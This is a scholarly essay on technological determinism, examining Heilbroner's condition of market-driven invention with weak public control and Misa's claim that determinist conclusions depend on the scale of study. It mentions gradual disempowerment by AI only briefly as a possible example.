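# Conditional and scale-dependent technological determinism, and whether it describes gradual disempowerment by AI

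## What technological determinism claims, and how a condition or a scale limits it

Technological determinism is a family of views in the history and philosophy of technology that stress the autonomy of technological change and its power to shape society. Smith (1994), in the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist". Few scholars now defend Marx's sentence as it stands, but two weaker positions have lasted better. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued that technology steers society only under certain social conditions, which he found in market economies with weak public control. The historian Thomas Misa argued that the answer to whether technology steers society depends on how much history one looks at once.

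According to the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden takeover. Competition between firms and between states plays a large part in the hypothesis, so it may be an example of the weaker, limited kind of technological determinism.

### What counts as technology

The word "technology" covers at least four things. In a steam-powered cotton mill, the engine and the spinning frames are artefacts, objects that people make for a purpose. Knowing how to run them, or how to cast an iron cylinder accurately enough to hold steam, is technique. The factory, with its owner, managers, wages and fixed hours, is an institution. The engine, coal supply, machine shops, canals and factories together form a system, in which no part works for long without the others.

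A wide definition of technology makes determinism easy to defend but trivial. If "steam technology" already includes the factory's managers and working hours, then the claim that steam technology brought the factory is partly true by definition. The political scientist Bruce Bimber made this point in his chapter of the 1994 collection. According to Martin's review of the book, Bimber thought the definition should include only artefacts, because including production processes makes society part of the cause. But a steam engine changes nothing unless somebody knows how to use it. A workable middle course is to count artefacts and the techniques of using them as technology, and to treat institutions as things that technology may or may not affect. The anthropologist Leslie White, one of the stronger determinists, drew the line in about the same place.

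Some philosophers doubt that anyone can draw a line between technology and the rest of culture. Buzzoni (2020), in *Is Technology an Autonomous Process?*, objects that determinists and many of their critics assume technology is a separate sphere, identifiable apart from art, ethics or pure science. He argues that if technology were separate, its easy entry into all the other spheres would be hard to explain. The objection is fair against claims about technology in general, but weaker against a claim about a particular engine and particular working hours, because a historian can tell the engine from the hours without a theory of culture as a whole.

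Determinists make two claims about technology, and a person can accept either one alone. The first is that technology develops autonomously, with new devices following from earlier ones by a logic that no single inventor, buyer or government can alter much. The second is that technology, once in use, shapes how people work, live together and govern. Someone could believe that a parliament freely decides whether to build a railway and that the railway then determines where towns grow. Someone else could believe that new machines are inevitable but doubt that they change much outside the workshop. Martin calls the definitions in the 1994 collection similar, but they differ in whether they include the first claim. Michael L. Smith's definition covers both claims, describing determinism as the belief that innovation drives social progress and itself follows an "inevitable" course. Thomas Hughes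 mentions only technical forces that determine social and cultural changes, and doesn't say where those forces come from.

### Hard and soft versions, and the people who reject both

Hard determinism leaves little or no room for human choice, and hardly anybody holds it. The closest example Buzzoni found was Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, who makes an exception for one free act, the revolution against technology itself. The writers usually named as hard determinists (Thorstein Veblen, William Ogburn, White and the French sociologist Jacques Ellul) come close in some passages, but Buzzoni finds that they generally concede some influence to society or individuals. White, for instance, grants that technology, social organisation and ideas all act on one another, but insists that technology has the primary role.

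Soft determinism treats technology as one strong cause among several. The label in this debate comes from Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), which borrowed it from William James. Soft determinism can become too weak a claim. Martin observes that mutual interaction between technology and society seems to be the standard position among historians in the field, but this position settles little because it does not specify which has the stronger influence, or when.

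Constructivists, by contrast, explain technologies by the choices, interests and interpretations of social groups, such as who wanted a device, what they thought it was for, and who had the power to get it built. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* distinguishes three varieties. Strong constructivists refuse to attribute any properties or effects to a device apart from how groups interpret it. Mild constructivists hold that social factors shape technologies, but allow that the finished technology may have effects of its own. Actor-network theorists place people and devices in one network and give neither priority. Mild constructivism is compatible with soft determinism, and much of the disagreement between constructivists and determinists is about emphasis.

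The constructivists' best evidence is historical, and Martin singles out two chapters of the 1994 collection. Richard Bulliet studied block printing, the harnessing of horses and wheeled transport in Islamic countries before industrialisation, and found that social barriers kept all three out of mainstream culture. Peter Perdue compared farming in China, medieval western Europe and eighteenth-century Russia. He found that no single driving force, whether technology, population or class structure, fitted the record, and proposed instead an equilibrium in which several factors reinforce one another. Bulliet's cases in particular count against the view that a useful device spreads by itself, but they don't show how long such barriers last or what kind of pressure they can withstand.

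The term "technological determinism" has a poor reputation among specialists. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe describes it as predominantly a critic's term, used to dismiss certain theories and empirical claims. He searched Google Scholar for the term within three leading journals of the field (*Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science* and *Technology and Culture*) and took the 20 highest-ranked references from each. These 60 references are evidence only of how the term is regarded among readers of those journals, and its poor reputation there is not an argument against the view itself.

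Technological determinism is still common outside the field. Martin describes teaching technology studies as a constant struggle against students' unthinking determinism. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses a recent example, the October 2025 video lecture "AI could wipe out the working class" by US senator Bernie Sanders, who never uses the term.

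### A condition and a scale

What soft determinism lacks is a statement of where the influence of technology is strong. There are two quite different ways to supply one.

A conditional claim has the form "while C holds, technology T pushes society towards S", where S is a state of society and C is a scope condition, a circumstance that must hold for the theory to apply. "Pushes towards" is weaker than "brings about" because an accident or a new law can still divert society from S. The pressure remains, however, and S becomes likely again for as long as C lasts. A conditional determinist adds that once C lapses, the direction is no longer predictable, though S may still come about for other reasons. A historian must also be able to check whether C held without knowing whether S occurred. If C only means "whenever nothing prevents S", no counterexample is possible and the claim is uninformative.

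A scale-dependent claim is that the outcome S is fixed under a coarse description and open under a fine one. Let H be the set of detailed histories that could follow from some starting point, each specifying such things as who invents what, which firm buys it and which town riots. A coarse description is a rule g that sorts those histories into a few large classes, such as "by 1900 most cloth comes from factories" and "by 1900 most cloth comes from cottages". S is fixed at the coarse scale if g(h) = S for every, or nearly every, history h in H. It is open at the fine scale if H contains many histories that differ in their details. Two historians of the same century can therefore both be right if one reports that the result was never in doubt and the other that the details depended on local decisions.

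Making g coarse enough can make a claim like this trivially true. For example, "In 1900 people will use tools of some sort" is true in every history. A scale-dependent claim is worth making only if the classes are fixed in advance and S excludes something that people at the time could seriously have expected.

A deterministic claim can be limited by a condition without being limited by scale, and the reverse. Heilbroner noted that the steam-mill needed operatives who worked at the factory site, to the timetable set by turning the machinery on and off. This is true of each mill and each spinner in it, not only at a larger scale, but it depends on a single engine powering every machine in the building. If each machine has its own motor, this reason for common hours is gone.

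The blog post *technological inevitability* (2008) reconstructs the logic behind determinist readings of Marx as an argument limited by scale but not by a condition. A new technology opens up possibilities, and people notice them and invest. Any one venture may fail, but enough succeed that the technology's potential is realised in the long run. The argument as given includes no condition under which this process would stop. A critic may suspect a hidden one, such as that people must be free to invest and keep the proceeds, but adding it would produce a different argument.

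A claim with both limits would be that as long as mills sell in open competition and no authority restrains them, most of the trade moves to the cheapest source of power within a few decades, though nobody can predict which mill will switch first or which owner will go bankrupt. Marx's line about the mills, taken by itself, has neither limit. It applies to every society with a hand-mill, at any level of detail. The Roman Republic had hand-mills but no feudal lords, which is enough to refute the literal claim.

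The two limits are easy to confuse because both turn "always" into "sometimes". But a condition is a fact about the world, which people can sometimes change, while a scale is part of the description. A historian who turns from a whole century to a single workshop changes nothing in the century or the workshop. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who dislikes S. If the claim is conditional, removing C would stop the push toward S. If it is purely scale-dependent, it gives them no condition to remove, and it also suggests that local resistance, however successful in one town, will not show up in the total.

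Evidence also bears differently on scale-dependent and conditional claims. One town that kept its hand-looms doesn't refute a claim about the whole trade over a century, and a society in which C never held doesn't refute a conditional claim. A conditional claim can be defended too easily, though. In response to Bulliet's cases, a conditional determinist may say that the societies he studied lacked whatever drives adoption elsewhere. That is a good answer if the determinist specified the missing factor before seeing the cases, but otherwise it is an evasion.

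Differences of scale may also explain part of the hostility that Dafoe describes. Misa found that scholars who give machines a causal role in history take a macro perspective, covering whole economies or long periods, and that this role disappears in micro studies of single workplaces or inventions. Brey (2003), in *Theorizing Modernity and Technology*, describes a similar split between two disciplines. He says that technology studies works mostly at the micro level or a little above it, that modernity theory works at the macro level, often in determinist terms, and that the two levels are difficult to link. If Brey is right, one would expect to find few determinists in a technology studies journal, whether or not large-scale determinism is true.

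### Whether a limited determinism deserves the name

Bimber would have objected to most of this vocabulary. He separated three senses in which people speak of technological determinism.

In the normative sense, technology counts as autonomous when a society has stopped arguing about the ends that technology serves. Efficiency and productivity have become what Bimber, quoted by Buzzoni, calls "surrogates for value-based debate". Buzzoni places Lewis Mumford, Herbert Marcuse and Jürgen Habermas here. In the law-like sense, which Bimber called nomological, technology develops and causes social change whatever people want or do about it. In the sense of unintended consequences, the claim is only that nobody can foresee what a new technology will do.

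Bimber asked whether each sense of technological determinism is both technological and deterministic, and found that only the law-like sense is. The normative sense depends on cultural attitudes, which a society could in principle revise by reopening the argument. The unintended-consequences sense fails on both counts, because such consequences are not specific to technology (laws, wars and marriages have them too) and an effect that nobody foresaw need not have been inevitable. Martin and Buzzoni both point out that hardly anyone holds the law-like view, so Bimber's test leaves the term precise but almost unused. The test would also rule out conditional determinism, since Bimber could argue that if technology steers society only while some social arrangement lasts, it is the arrangement that steers society.

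The reply is that determinism comes in degrees and can hold only under certain conditions. Paragas and Lin, in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, treat technological and social determinism as the ends of a continuum. Dafoe likewise applies the term to claims that put more emphasis than others do on technology's autonomy and its power to shape society. Ordinary causal laws also depend on conditions. A struck match lights only if oxygen is present, but we still say that the striking, not the oxygen, lit it.

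Despite that comparison, Bimber's objection may still hold in some cases, because the condition alone might explain the outcome. We can test this by keeping the market as it is and replacing hand-powered spinning with steam. If the work moves from cottages to factories, the technology made the difference, even though it needed the market to do so. If the same change would have come with any technology, the market caused it, and "technological" is the wrong word. Whether the objection holds is therefore partly an empirical question, and the answer can differ from case to case. Bimber's normative sense can also supply the condition C, though he did not intend it to, because a society may or may not refuse to debate the ends of technology.

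From here on, "technological determinism" refers to the whole family of views, and "hard" to the versions that leave little or no room for choice, which is close to Bimber's law-like sense. A claim counts as conditional only if it specifies its condition C, and as scale-dependent only if it specifies the description under which the outcome is fixed. As Bimber warns, a determinist's definition of a technology must not already include the effect attributed to it.

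## Heilbroner's argument that machines make history under capitalism

Robert Heilbroner's 1967 essay, which Smith credits with renewing the debate on determinism among historians of technology, specifies a condition only on its last pages. Heilbroner first made the case that technology drives society, then raised objections to it, and reached the condition by asking what remained of the case. He asked only whether production technology determines the social and economic order, which is the claim in Marx's sentence about the mills. He set aside the effects of weapons on politics, of radio and television on attitudes, and of technology on daily life.

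He didn't number his premises, but the argument comes down to five of them and a conclusion:

1. Every society that wants to develop its production technology has to go through the same stages in the same order.
2. The order holds because each stage needs knowledge and industrial skill that only earlier stages provide.
3. Each production technology, once in use, needs a workforce of a certain kind and a certain form of supervision.
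4. A society's institutions affect whether it invents, what it invents for, and which machines it adopts.
5. In Western societies since about 1700, institutions have kept new production technology coming and helped it spread, while public bodies able to steer it have stayed weak.
6. In those societies, therefore, technology changes the organisation of work in a direction that is in principle predictable, and people experience the change as something imposed on them.

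### A fixed sequence of machines

Heilbroner believed that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because it is the next stage on a single path. He thought no society could reach hydroelectric power before mastering steam, or nuclear power before living with electricity. He knew of no empirical studies of the question and called his three pieces of evidence suggestive.

Heilbroner's first piece of evidence is simultaneous invention. Several people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which would be unlikely if inventors found ideas at random. Heilbroner concluded that they work along a shared frontier of knowledge. He added that inventions arrive in clusters, and quoted the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who had counted 21 basically different means of flying and at least eight methods of geophysical prospecting. His next piece of evidence is the absence of leaps.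 Most advances are small steps from what came before. For example, nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. Finally, he thought technology was predictable. He suggested that many scientists would be willing to forecast its general capabilities 25 or even 50 years ahead, though not the dates of particular discoveries.

Heilbroner saw two constraints behind this evidence. First, people can't build things that require knowledge they don't yet have, though they may take a long time to apply what they do know. Second, they need material competence. Making a steam engine requires some understanding of steam, but also the ability to cast large iron cylinders with tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. One workshop's skill isn't enough either, because many industries must adjust their products to fit a change in a key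 machine. That requires specialised industries, and specialisation requires capital, which accumulates slowly. Heilbroner gave Charles Babbage's calculator as an example of a machine invented too early.

These constraints prove less than he claimed. Suppose that machine A provides skills needed for both B and C, but neither B nor C needs the other. After building A, a society could build B and then C, C and then B, or only B. Prerequisites rule out some histories but leave many others open. They produce a single path only if they form a chain, in which each machine needs the one immediately before it. Some of Heilbroner's own examples don't fit a chain. A hydroelectric plant, for instance, runs on falling water, so it needs the steam-mill only indirectly, through the machine shops and capital that the steam age left behind.

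Heilbroner acknowledged in a footnote that the knowledge constraint also leaves open whether knowledge itself grows in fixed stages. He guessed that it might. Science in classical Greece, China, the Arab world and the West since the Renaissance seemed to him to have developed along roughly parallel lines, when viewed in broad outline rather than in detail. That condition limits the claim to a broad scale, but he didn't develop the point.

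Hindsight is another problem, because a historian who works backwards from the steam-mill will always find a series of steps leading up to it, whether or not other series were possible. Heilbroner warned about this himself, and admitted that advances look incremental "particularly in retrospect". Gilfillan's clusters can support either side, since 21 means of flying suggest both that the time for flight had come and that the state of knowledge left a lot of room for choice between designs. Simultaneous invention may only show that inventors were responding to the same demand. On predictability, Heilbroner cited a catalogue of embarrassing forecasts but never counted the successes against the failures. The modest claim that machines have prerequisites, so that no society can choose its next technology freely, survives these objections and may be all that the rest of his argument needs.

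Hero of Alexandria's steam engine, the aeolipile, is an awkward case for Heilbroner's sequence of machines, since Hero described it some seventeen centuries before Watt. Heilbroner replied that his sequence concerns machines in productive use, and that Hero's engine was an expensive toy. He gave two possible explanations for why nobody in antiquity built a steam-mill. Ancient metalworking was not good enough, which is an example of the constraint of material competence, or slave labour, which generally discourages the use of machinery, was the obstacle, which is a fact about institutions. Both conditions were present in the ancient world, so we can't tell from Hero's engine which of them mattered.

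The ancient water mill is a better test. *technological inevitability* lists it among the technologies that never fully developed. Ancient builders could make working water mills, which makes a lack of basic technical skill a less likely explanation and institutions a more likely one. The post also mentions Betamax, the home video format that lost to VHS in a competitive market. But people got home video recorders anyway, so Betamax is evidence only against the claim that one can predict which design will win.

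### What machines require of workers

Heilbroner's premise that machines shape work covers both who does the work and who supervises it. By the "hand-mill" he meant late medieval technology in general, which employed skilled or semiskilled craftsmen at home or in small workshops, with widely varying hours and seasons. Steam technology needed less-skilled operatives working in one place at fixed hours. Electronics raised the share of skilled attendants again, and he expected automation to change the mix further and perhaps to reduce labour time drastically. Supervision changed as well, from a master and his men in the eighteenth-century workshop to managers and operatives in the factory, and then to the more elaborate controls of a semi-automated plant.

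Heilbroner did not think that technology determines who owns it, since the Soviet Union called itself socialist while using much the same technology as the capitalist countries. He thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you society with the "industrial manager" instead of the "industrial capitalist". He expected computers to bring technicians and bureaucrats, but did not say whether the society using them would be capitalist or socialist.

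Shaw (1979), in *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord*, finds in Marx a distinction between work relations and ownership relations. Work relations are the technical arrangements that production cannot go on without, such as who must stand where and when. Ownership relations determine who controls the machines and the product. In these terms, Heilbroner claimed that technology largely fixes work relations but leaves ownership open. This limit is a big concession, because lords and capitalists are defined mainly by what they own.

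The historical evidence suggests that Heilbroner should have conceded somewhat more. Much of it appears in *Marx and the Machine* (MacKenzie 1984), a sociologist's survey of what historians had found since Marx wrote. In the eighteenth century, some British textile employers moved their workers from cottages into central workshops without changing the technique. MacKenzie notes that this is not quite a pure case, because the employers also divided up the work to some extent. Still, the workers came under one roof and direct supervision before any new machine required it. By the previous section's test, which keeps the market as it is and changes only the technology, part of what people attribute to the steam-mill was the employers' doing. Conversely, paid work at home survived the steam engine and still flourished in the early 1980s, even in some technologically advanced industries.

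The self-acting mule, a largely automatic spinning machine, is a test of Heilbroner's claim about hierarchy. Andrew Ure, a champion of the factory system, announced in 1835 that it would restore order among the workers by making skilled spinners dispensable. According to research by William Lazonick that MacKenzie reports, this did not happen in Lancashire. The adult male spinners stayed on as minders of the new machines, built a strong union and won standard wage lists. Employers kept them partly because it was useful to have minders in charge of the "piecers", the assistants who joined broken threads. In New England, mill owners preferred a different machine, the ring spinner, which its supporters promoted as a way to control troublesome workers, in this case the minders of self-acting mules. Wherever the mule was used, somebody had to be in the mill while it was running, so the part of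 the premise about place and timetable still holds, but the mule did not determine how much authority the minder had.

Designers can also affect how much skill a machine needs. Heilbroner granted this, noting that engineers allow for the education and wages of the workers they expect to employ. David Noble's study of automatic machine tools, which MacKenzie also discusses, compares record-playback, in which the machine repeats movements recorded from a skilled machinist, with numerical control, in which it follows a program prepared elsewhere. Noble argued that both may have been workable, and that managers favoured numerical control because it took control of the pace of work away from machinists. He also found that managers still needed experienced machinists, since tools wear down and metal bends. Physical requirements therefore limit what jobs are possible, but they leave a range of options,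 and the choice among them often depends on who has power.

### Whether capitalism or the steam-mill came first

Heilbroner used Marx's sentence about the hand-mill as the standard statement of determinism. MacKenzie thought the sentence, which Marx wrote as an aside, was a misleading summary of Marx's views and historically inaccurate. According to the historian Marc Bloch, feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they could extract dues more easily from peasants who had to bring their grain to a central water mill.

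MacKenzie separated the thesis that machines make history from the thesis that technical change is autonomous, meaning that social factors don't cause it. A strong determinist needs both. In *Capital* (1867), Marx's longest discussion of machinery, MacKenzie found an account that contradicts the autonomy thesis. It starts with a change in social relations, without any new technology. Impoverished artisans became employees, often working at home on the same kinds of wheel and loom as before. These workers were hard to discipline. Many stayed away on Mondays, and some embezzled the raw materials. Employers responded by gathering them together and dividing their tasks, until a wire could pass through the hands of 72 or even 92 specialised workers before it became a needle. But workers could still use their hand skill to resist, and employers wanted machines partly to overcome that resistance.

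Marx even played down the steam engine, holding that the industrial revolution began with the part of the machine that does the worker's job, such as the spindles, and that changes in the power source were secondary. In a later study of steam power in the cotton industry, G. N. von Tunzelmann largely agreed with Marx that engines changed in response to relations between employers and workers. Mill owners wanted more work out of each hour, which helped push up boiler pressures and running speeds.

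Shaw defends the determinist reading, relying on Marx's 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* and on similar passages from throughout Marx's career. In these, the growth of society's "productive forces" eventually changes the relations under which people produce. Shaw allows that the relations also influence the forces, but says Marx always treated the forces as decisive in the long run. On this view, *Capital* describes how capitalists exploit and develop productive forces within capitalism, while Marx's larger theory explains why one economic order replaces another. Stillman, in *Marx Myths and Legends*, observes that readers have used the preface to support readings from soft to hard determinism.

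The argument depends on what "productive forces" means. Shaw includes human labour-power, with its skills, knowledge and experience, and accepts that this makes "technological determinism" a slight misnomer. MacKenzie thinks the problem goes well beyond the label, because if human skill and purpose are among the driving forces, people make history at least as much as machines do. He is right, whatever Marx intended. Shaw's Marx may be a determinist of some kind, but his theory is not mainly about technology as defined here, meaning artefacts and the techniques of using them.

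MacKenzie doesn't treat Marx's history as proven. Marx relied on writers like Ure, who are good evidence of what employers hoped machines would do but poor evidence of the machines' actual effects. Detailed studies of particular inventions were still too rare in 1984 to support a confident generalisation. But if Marx's account in *Capital* is even partly right, the steam-mill was not the first cause, and Heilbroner had already conceded this. He wrote that the steam-mill gave us the industrial capitalist, but also that "the rising inventor-manufacturer" gave us the steam-mill.

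### From three objections to a condition

Heilbroner raised three objections to the determinism he had argued for. First, invention is a social activity, and some societies engage in it far more than others. His examples were the peoples of the Kalahari and New Guinea, who had kept a neolithic technology, and classical China, which had great technical expertise but neglected production. Second, the direction of invention responds to incentives, so a society that rewards weapons will get better weapons. Third, a machine must fit existing institutions. Labour-saving machinery has little appeal where labour is cheap, as does mass production where there is no mass market.

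In response to these objections, Heilbroner looked for the period in which they had least force, and settled on Western society since 1700. A market system based on private property gave people a standing incentive to invent and directed their inventiveness towards production. The market also governed whether a new machine spread, which gave adoption what he called an "automatic" aspect. From the mid-nineteenth century, organised science added a source of new technology that was partly independent of the market. In this setting, conditions that would elsewhere be an obstacle to determinism help bring it about.

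Heilbroner concluded that technological determinism is a problem peculiar to one historical epoch, that of "high capitalism and low socialism". In that epoch, the system releases technical change, so that new methods keep appearing and spreading, but the agencies able to control or guide technology are still rudimentary. Technology appears to be an independent force only where both conditions hold, and a society can meet either without the other. For example, a society with no interest in new machines may have no agency to control them, while one that invents rapidly could in principle have strong public control.

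Heilbroner explicitly extended his argument beyond capitalism to a socialism "based on maximizing production or minimizing costs". Martin therefore reads him too narrowly, as arguing that technology develops in a single direction "under capitalism, and only capitalism", through the autonomous operation of the market. A planning ministry that judges its factories by output will adopt any machine that raises output, even without a market. Such a state can be said to lack agencies of control even though a planned economy has more officials than most, probably because control over the economy is different from control over technology. A ministry that pursues only output has decided in advance to accept any technology that raises it.

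One of Heilbroner's own examples causes trouble for his condition. Interchangeable parts, made so precisely that any one will fit any copy of the product, first appeared in France and then, independently, in England. They did not catch on in either country, for lack of government interest or market demand, but succeeded in the United States. The independent English start fits his claim about simultaneous invention. The failure in England fits less well with automatic adoption, because England belonged to the Western society in which, on his account, technology had been a major force since 1700. He can reply that the English market was working as usual but offered too little reward for the method. But then the condition alone doesn't predict which technologies will spread, and one also needs to know wages, the size of the market and what the government is buying.

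Heilbroner attributes the American success mainly to government support, and to the method's appeal in a country with high labour costs and no guild traditions. Government support is a form of guidance, so the agencies of guidance were not entirely rudimentary in this case, and they pushed in the same direction as the technology. Workers also resisted the method, even without guilds. MacKenzie cites Merritt Roe Smith's history of the armoury at Harpers Ferry, where skilled gunmakers fought the new system bitterly and sometimes violently, but ended up feeding and checking machines.

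### Maximising behaviour and the 1994 chapter

In both a market economy and an output-driven socialism, the people in charge maximise, meaning they choose whatever gives more output or lower cost. If they didn't, a cheaper machine would put no pressure on anyone, since an owner content with the present income could ignore it.

Shaw reads Marx as describing a similar mechanism, but one that operates in any period. On this reading, people are rational and don't want to lose productive gains, so they eventually change any social arrangement that wastes them. Shaw presents this as a rough generalisation about how humankind responds to productive progress. Heilbroner did not regard economic rationality as a human constant. *Rationality and Ideology in Economics* (2004) summarises his view that the idea of rationality underlying economic theory is specific to the emergence of capitalism. If so,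 maximising is part of the condition under which machines make history. A society that left a useful machine idle was not necessarily foolish, because its members may have had aims other than maximising.

This makes it harder to dismiss Bimber's objection that the condition, not the technology, determines the direction of change. People who maximise will respond to any change in costs, whether it comes from a new engine, a new trade route or a fall in wages. Their behaviour explains why they respond, but the technology can still explain the direction of the response, since a steam engine gives an owner a reason to gather workers in one place and a fall in wages doesn't. Heilbroner's claim therefore depends on both the maximising behaviour and the technology.

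A capitalist seeking profit may not choose the most efficient technology. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines at his Chicago factory which, in the account that MacKenzie cites, made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. He installed them to break the moulders' union, and abandoned them after three years, when the union had been destroyed. Anyone predicting his choice from the machines' technical merits would have got it wrong, because maximising profit over the long run may include using inferior technology for a time to win a fight over power.

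Heilbroner returned to the subject in "Technological Determinism Revisited", a new chapter for the 1994 collection, which also reprinted the original essay. Martin describes the chapter as backtracking towards a soft determinism in which technology and society influence each other. Heilbroner's position probably changed little, since the 1967 essay already used the label "soft determinism" and described technology as a mediating factor that both acts on society and is acted on by it. A blog review of Smith's collection nevertheless treats the 1967 essay as representative of Bimber's law-like determinism. That reading fits the essay's opening claim about one path of development much better than its conclusion. The two-part condition in the conclusion indicates when technology should strongly influence society, which the idea of mutual influence alone does not.

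### What would end the condition

Heilbroner expected the problem of determinism to last until there was "a degree of public control over technology far greater than anything that now exists". Such control would remove only one part of the condition, since invention could continue at full speed. In 1967 he saw the free play of markets already declining but the influence of science rising, and he predicted that technical change would continue at the same pace or faster. A decline of the market alone would therefore not end technological determinism.

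Heilbroner didn't describe what sufficient control would consist of. He said that during early capitalism, the ideology of laissez-faire had inhibited even the political control needed to soften the effects of new machines. Softening those effects takes less control than steering the technology itself. Britain's Ten Hours Act, for example, restricted the length of the working day, but according to Marx, one way employers responded was to run the engines faster. Von Tunzelmann thought the law may not have been the only cause, but agreed that the drive to get more labour out of a given time was important. To have control in Heilbroner's sense, a public body would presumably need the power to delay, redirect or refuse a technology, as well as to regulate the conditions of its use.

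Public control would end the process by which technologies arrive and spread without anyone making an overall decision about them, but it would not remove the requirements that machines impose once a society has adopted them. A parliament that freely chose to have steam-mills would still need people at the mill when the engine was running, unless engineers could design that requirement away.

Heilbroner also expected new technology to push society towards "a much greater degree of organization and deliberate control". If this came to include control over technology itself, technological determinism would help to end the lack of control that it depends on. But he may have meant mostly the control that managers exercise inside complicated plants and offices, which can increase greatly without the public having any say over which machines are developed next.

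The condition's weak point is the word "rudimentary". Heilbroner gave no measure of public control, so a defender could claim afterwards that any society that successfully refused a technology must have had strong enough agencies. To avoid this, one would have to list the relevant powers in advance, such as licensing, prohibition or public ownership of patents, and then check who held them and whether they could use them.

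## Misa's argument that the answer depends on the scale of study

While Heilbroner looked for the kind of society in which machines make history, Thomas Misa studied the scholars who say that they do. His 1988 article "How Machines Make History, and How Historians (and Others) Help Them to Do So", in the journal *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, reviews about ten years of writing on technology by philosophers, sociologists and historians. Misa found that they disagreed about technological determinism and that their positions tended to vary with the scale of their studies.

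### The survey and its pattern

Misa first compared the writers by field. Philosophers of technology were the most enthusiastic determinists, but historians disagreed among themselves. Business historians gave technology a determining role in shaping the modern corporation, while labour historians described in detail how workers blunted, transformed or even rejected the technologies that managers tried to introduce. Urban historians, historians of the physical sciences and historians of technology took positions in between.

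Misa thought that a writer's academic field explained only part of the pattern. He mainly claims that only writers with a macro perspective give technology a causal role, and that this role "is not present and is not possible" in micro studies. If so, the same split should appear within each field. For example, a business historian who follows one firm's decisions from week to week should sound less determinist than one who covers a century of American industry.

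Historians have studied the McCormick company of Chicago, which made harvesting machines, at both scales, and their work shows how such a contrast can arise. In *The Visible Hand* (1977), Alfred Chandler argued that large American firms run by salaried managers emerged because new technology in transport and production let goods flow in much greater volumes, and in many industries managers could coordinate that flow more cheaply than markets could. McCormick is one of his many examples. Its machines were complicated, so farmers who bought them needed demonstrations, credit and repairs. Independent dealers supplied these badly, and the company built its own sales organisation. On this account, any competent firm with the same product would have done something similar.

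Labour historians, by contrast, have written about the moulding machines that the same company bought to break a union. Nothing about the machines themselves explains the purchase. If the union had been weaker or the owner more patient, the company might never have bought them.

These accounts don't contradict each other. The moulding machines soon disappeared, while the sales organisation lasted, so a historian who compares the company of 1870 with the company of 1900 has little reason to mention the machines. But comparing the two accounts doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because one kind of historian studies managers and the other studies workers. A better test of Misa's claim would compare studies within a single field. Richard John reviewed two decades of responses to Chandler's book and found champions who elaborated its argument, critics who examined where it did not fit their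 own research, and sceptics who rejected it. Misa's claim would lead us to expect roughly this division, but the support is weak because John grouped the historians by their attitude to Chandler and not by the scale of their work.

### What a close study is able to find

Misa's phrase "is not present and is not possible" contains two claims: micro-scale books and articles do not give technology a causal role, and their method prevents them from doing so. If the second claim is true, the first is much weaker evidence against determinism, because micro studies would leave out technology's causal role even if it had one.

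We can see this with Bayes' rule. Let D be the hypothesis that technology fixed some large-scale outcome, and let E be the event that a micro study of the period reports no such influence. Then

P(D | E) / P(not D | E) = [P(E | D) / P(E | not D)] × [P(D) / P(not D)].

If no micro study could report the influence, then P(E | D) and P(E | not D) both equal 1. The fraction in the first pair of square brackets is then 1, so reading the study does not change the odds on D. A macro method that gave technology a causal role in every case would be just as uninformative.

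We should expect something like this from micro studies, because a cause that stays constant throughout a study can't show up in it. Suppose every weaver in a town can buy the same looms at the same prices. Any differences between their workshops must then come from something else, such as debts, family or temperament, and a historian of the town will write about those. Micro studies also take large things for granted. Brey gives the example of the sociologist Wiebe Bijker, who explained the fluorescent lamp as the product of negotiation between social groups, but treated General Electric, one of the parties, as a fixed entity. Bijker later said that his subject was the lamp and not the company.

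Still, "not possible" is too strong if a causal role means any influence at all. Brey mentions several writers who found such influence in particular devices. Bruno Latour described how hotels attach heavy weights to room keys so that guests will hand them in at reception. Langdon Winner argued that nuclear power plants need centralised, hierarchical management to operate safely, while solar power does not. According to Brey, most scholars who write such studies attribute the effect to a technology already in use in some social setting, not to powers the device has by itself. Their studies do not contain what Misa calls "the Machine", meaning technology in general as an independent force in history. Misa's claim is much more plausible if it is limited to technology in that sense.

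### Three explanations of the pattern

Misa's finding is about scholarship, and by itself it doesn't tell us whether technology shapes society. At least three explanations are compatible with it:

- **Illusion.** From far enough away, a series of local choices looks like a single force, and closer study dispels the impression.
- **Better evidence.** Micro historians know more about what happened, so when the two disagree we should believe the micro historians, including about the large-scale outcome.
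- **Different processes.** Some causes operate only across many workplaces or over long periods, so both groups may be reporting correctly on different things.

The wording of the 1988 article is closest to the first. Misa opens by saying that machines are "mute and illiterate", and that historians and others decide how far technology acts as an independent force. Macro historians, he writes, "deploy the Machine to make history". This suggests that authors assign technology its causal role.

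In a passage that Brey quotes, Misa objects that macro theories tend to "impute rationality" to the people they describe, or to assume that people's actions serve some function, and that this leads quickly to determinism. For example, a historian covering thousands of mills can't discover each owner's motives, so assumes that owners choose the cheaper method. On that assumption, costs determine what the owners do, and technology determines much of the costs. The explanation leaves out the owners' decisions because the historian assumed at the start that they would all do the same thing.

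This criticism applies to Heilbroner's argument but does not refute it. Where owners do maximise, as his condition requires, a historian who assumes that they do makes only a small mistake. McCormick's moulding machines show that the assumption can fail. Whether it fails often enough to matter over a century is an empirical question, which can't be settled just by pointing out the assumption.

Allan Dafoe attributes to Misa the second explanation, that micro evidence is better. Misa's vocabulary probably encourages this reading. He calls macro studies "order-driven" and micro studies "disorder-respecting", and says that micro studies focus on "historical contingency and variety of experience". A reader could easily conclude that macro scholars make assumptions while micro scholars look at the facts. The claim that detail dispels an illusion is also close to the claim that detail is better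 evidence.

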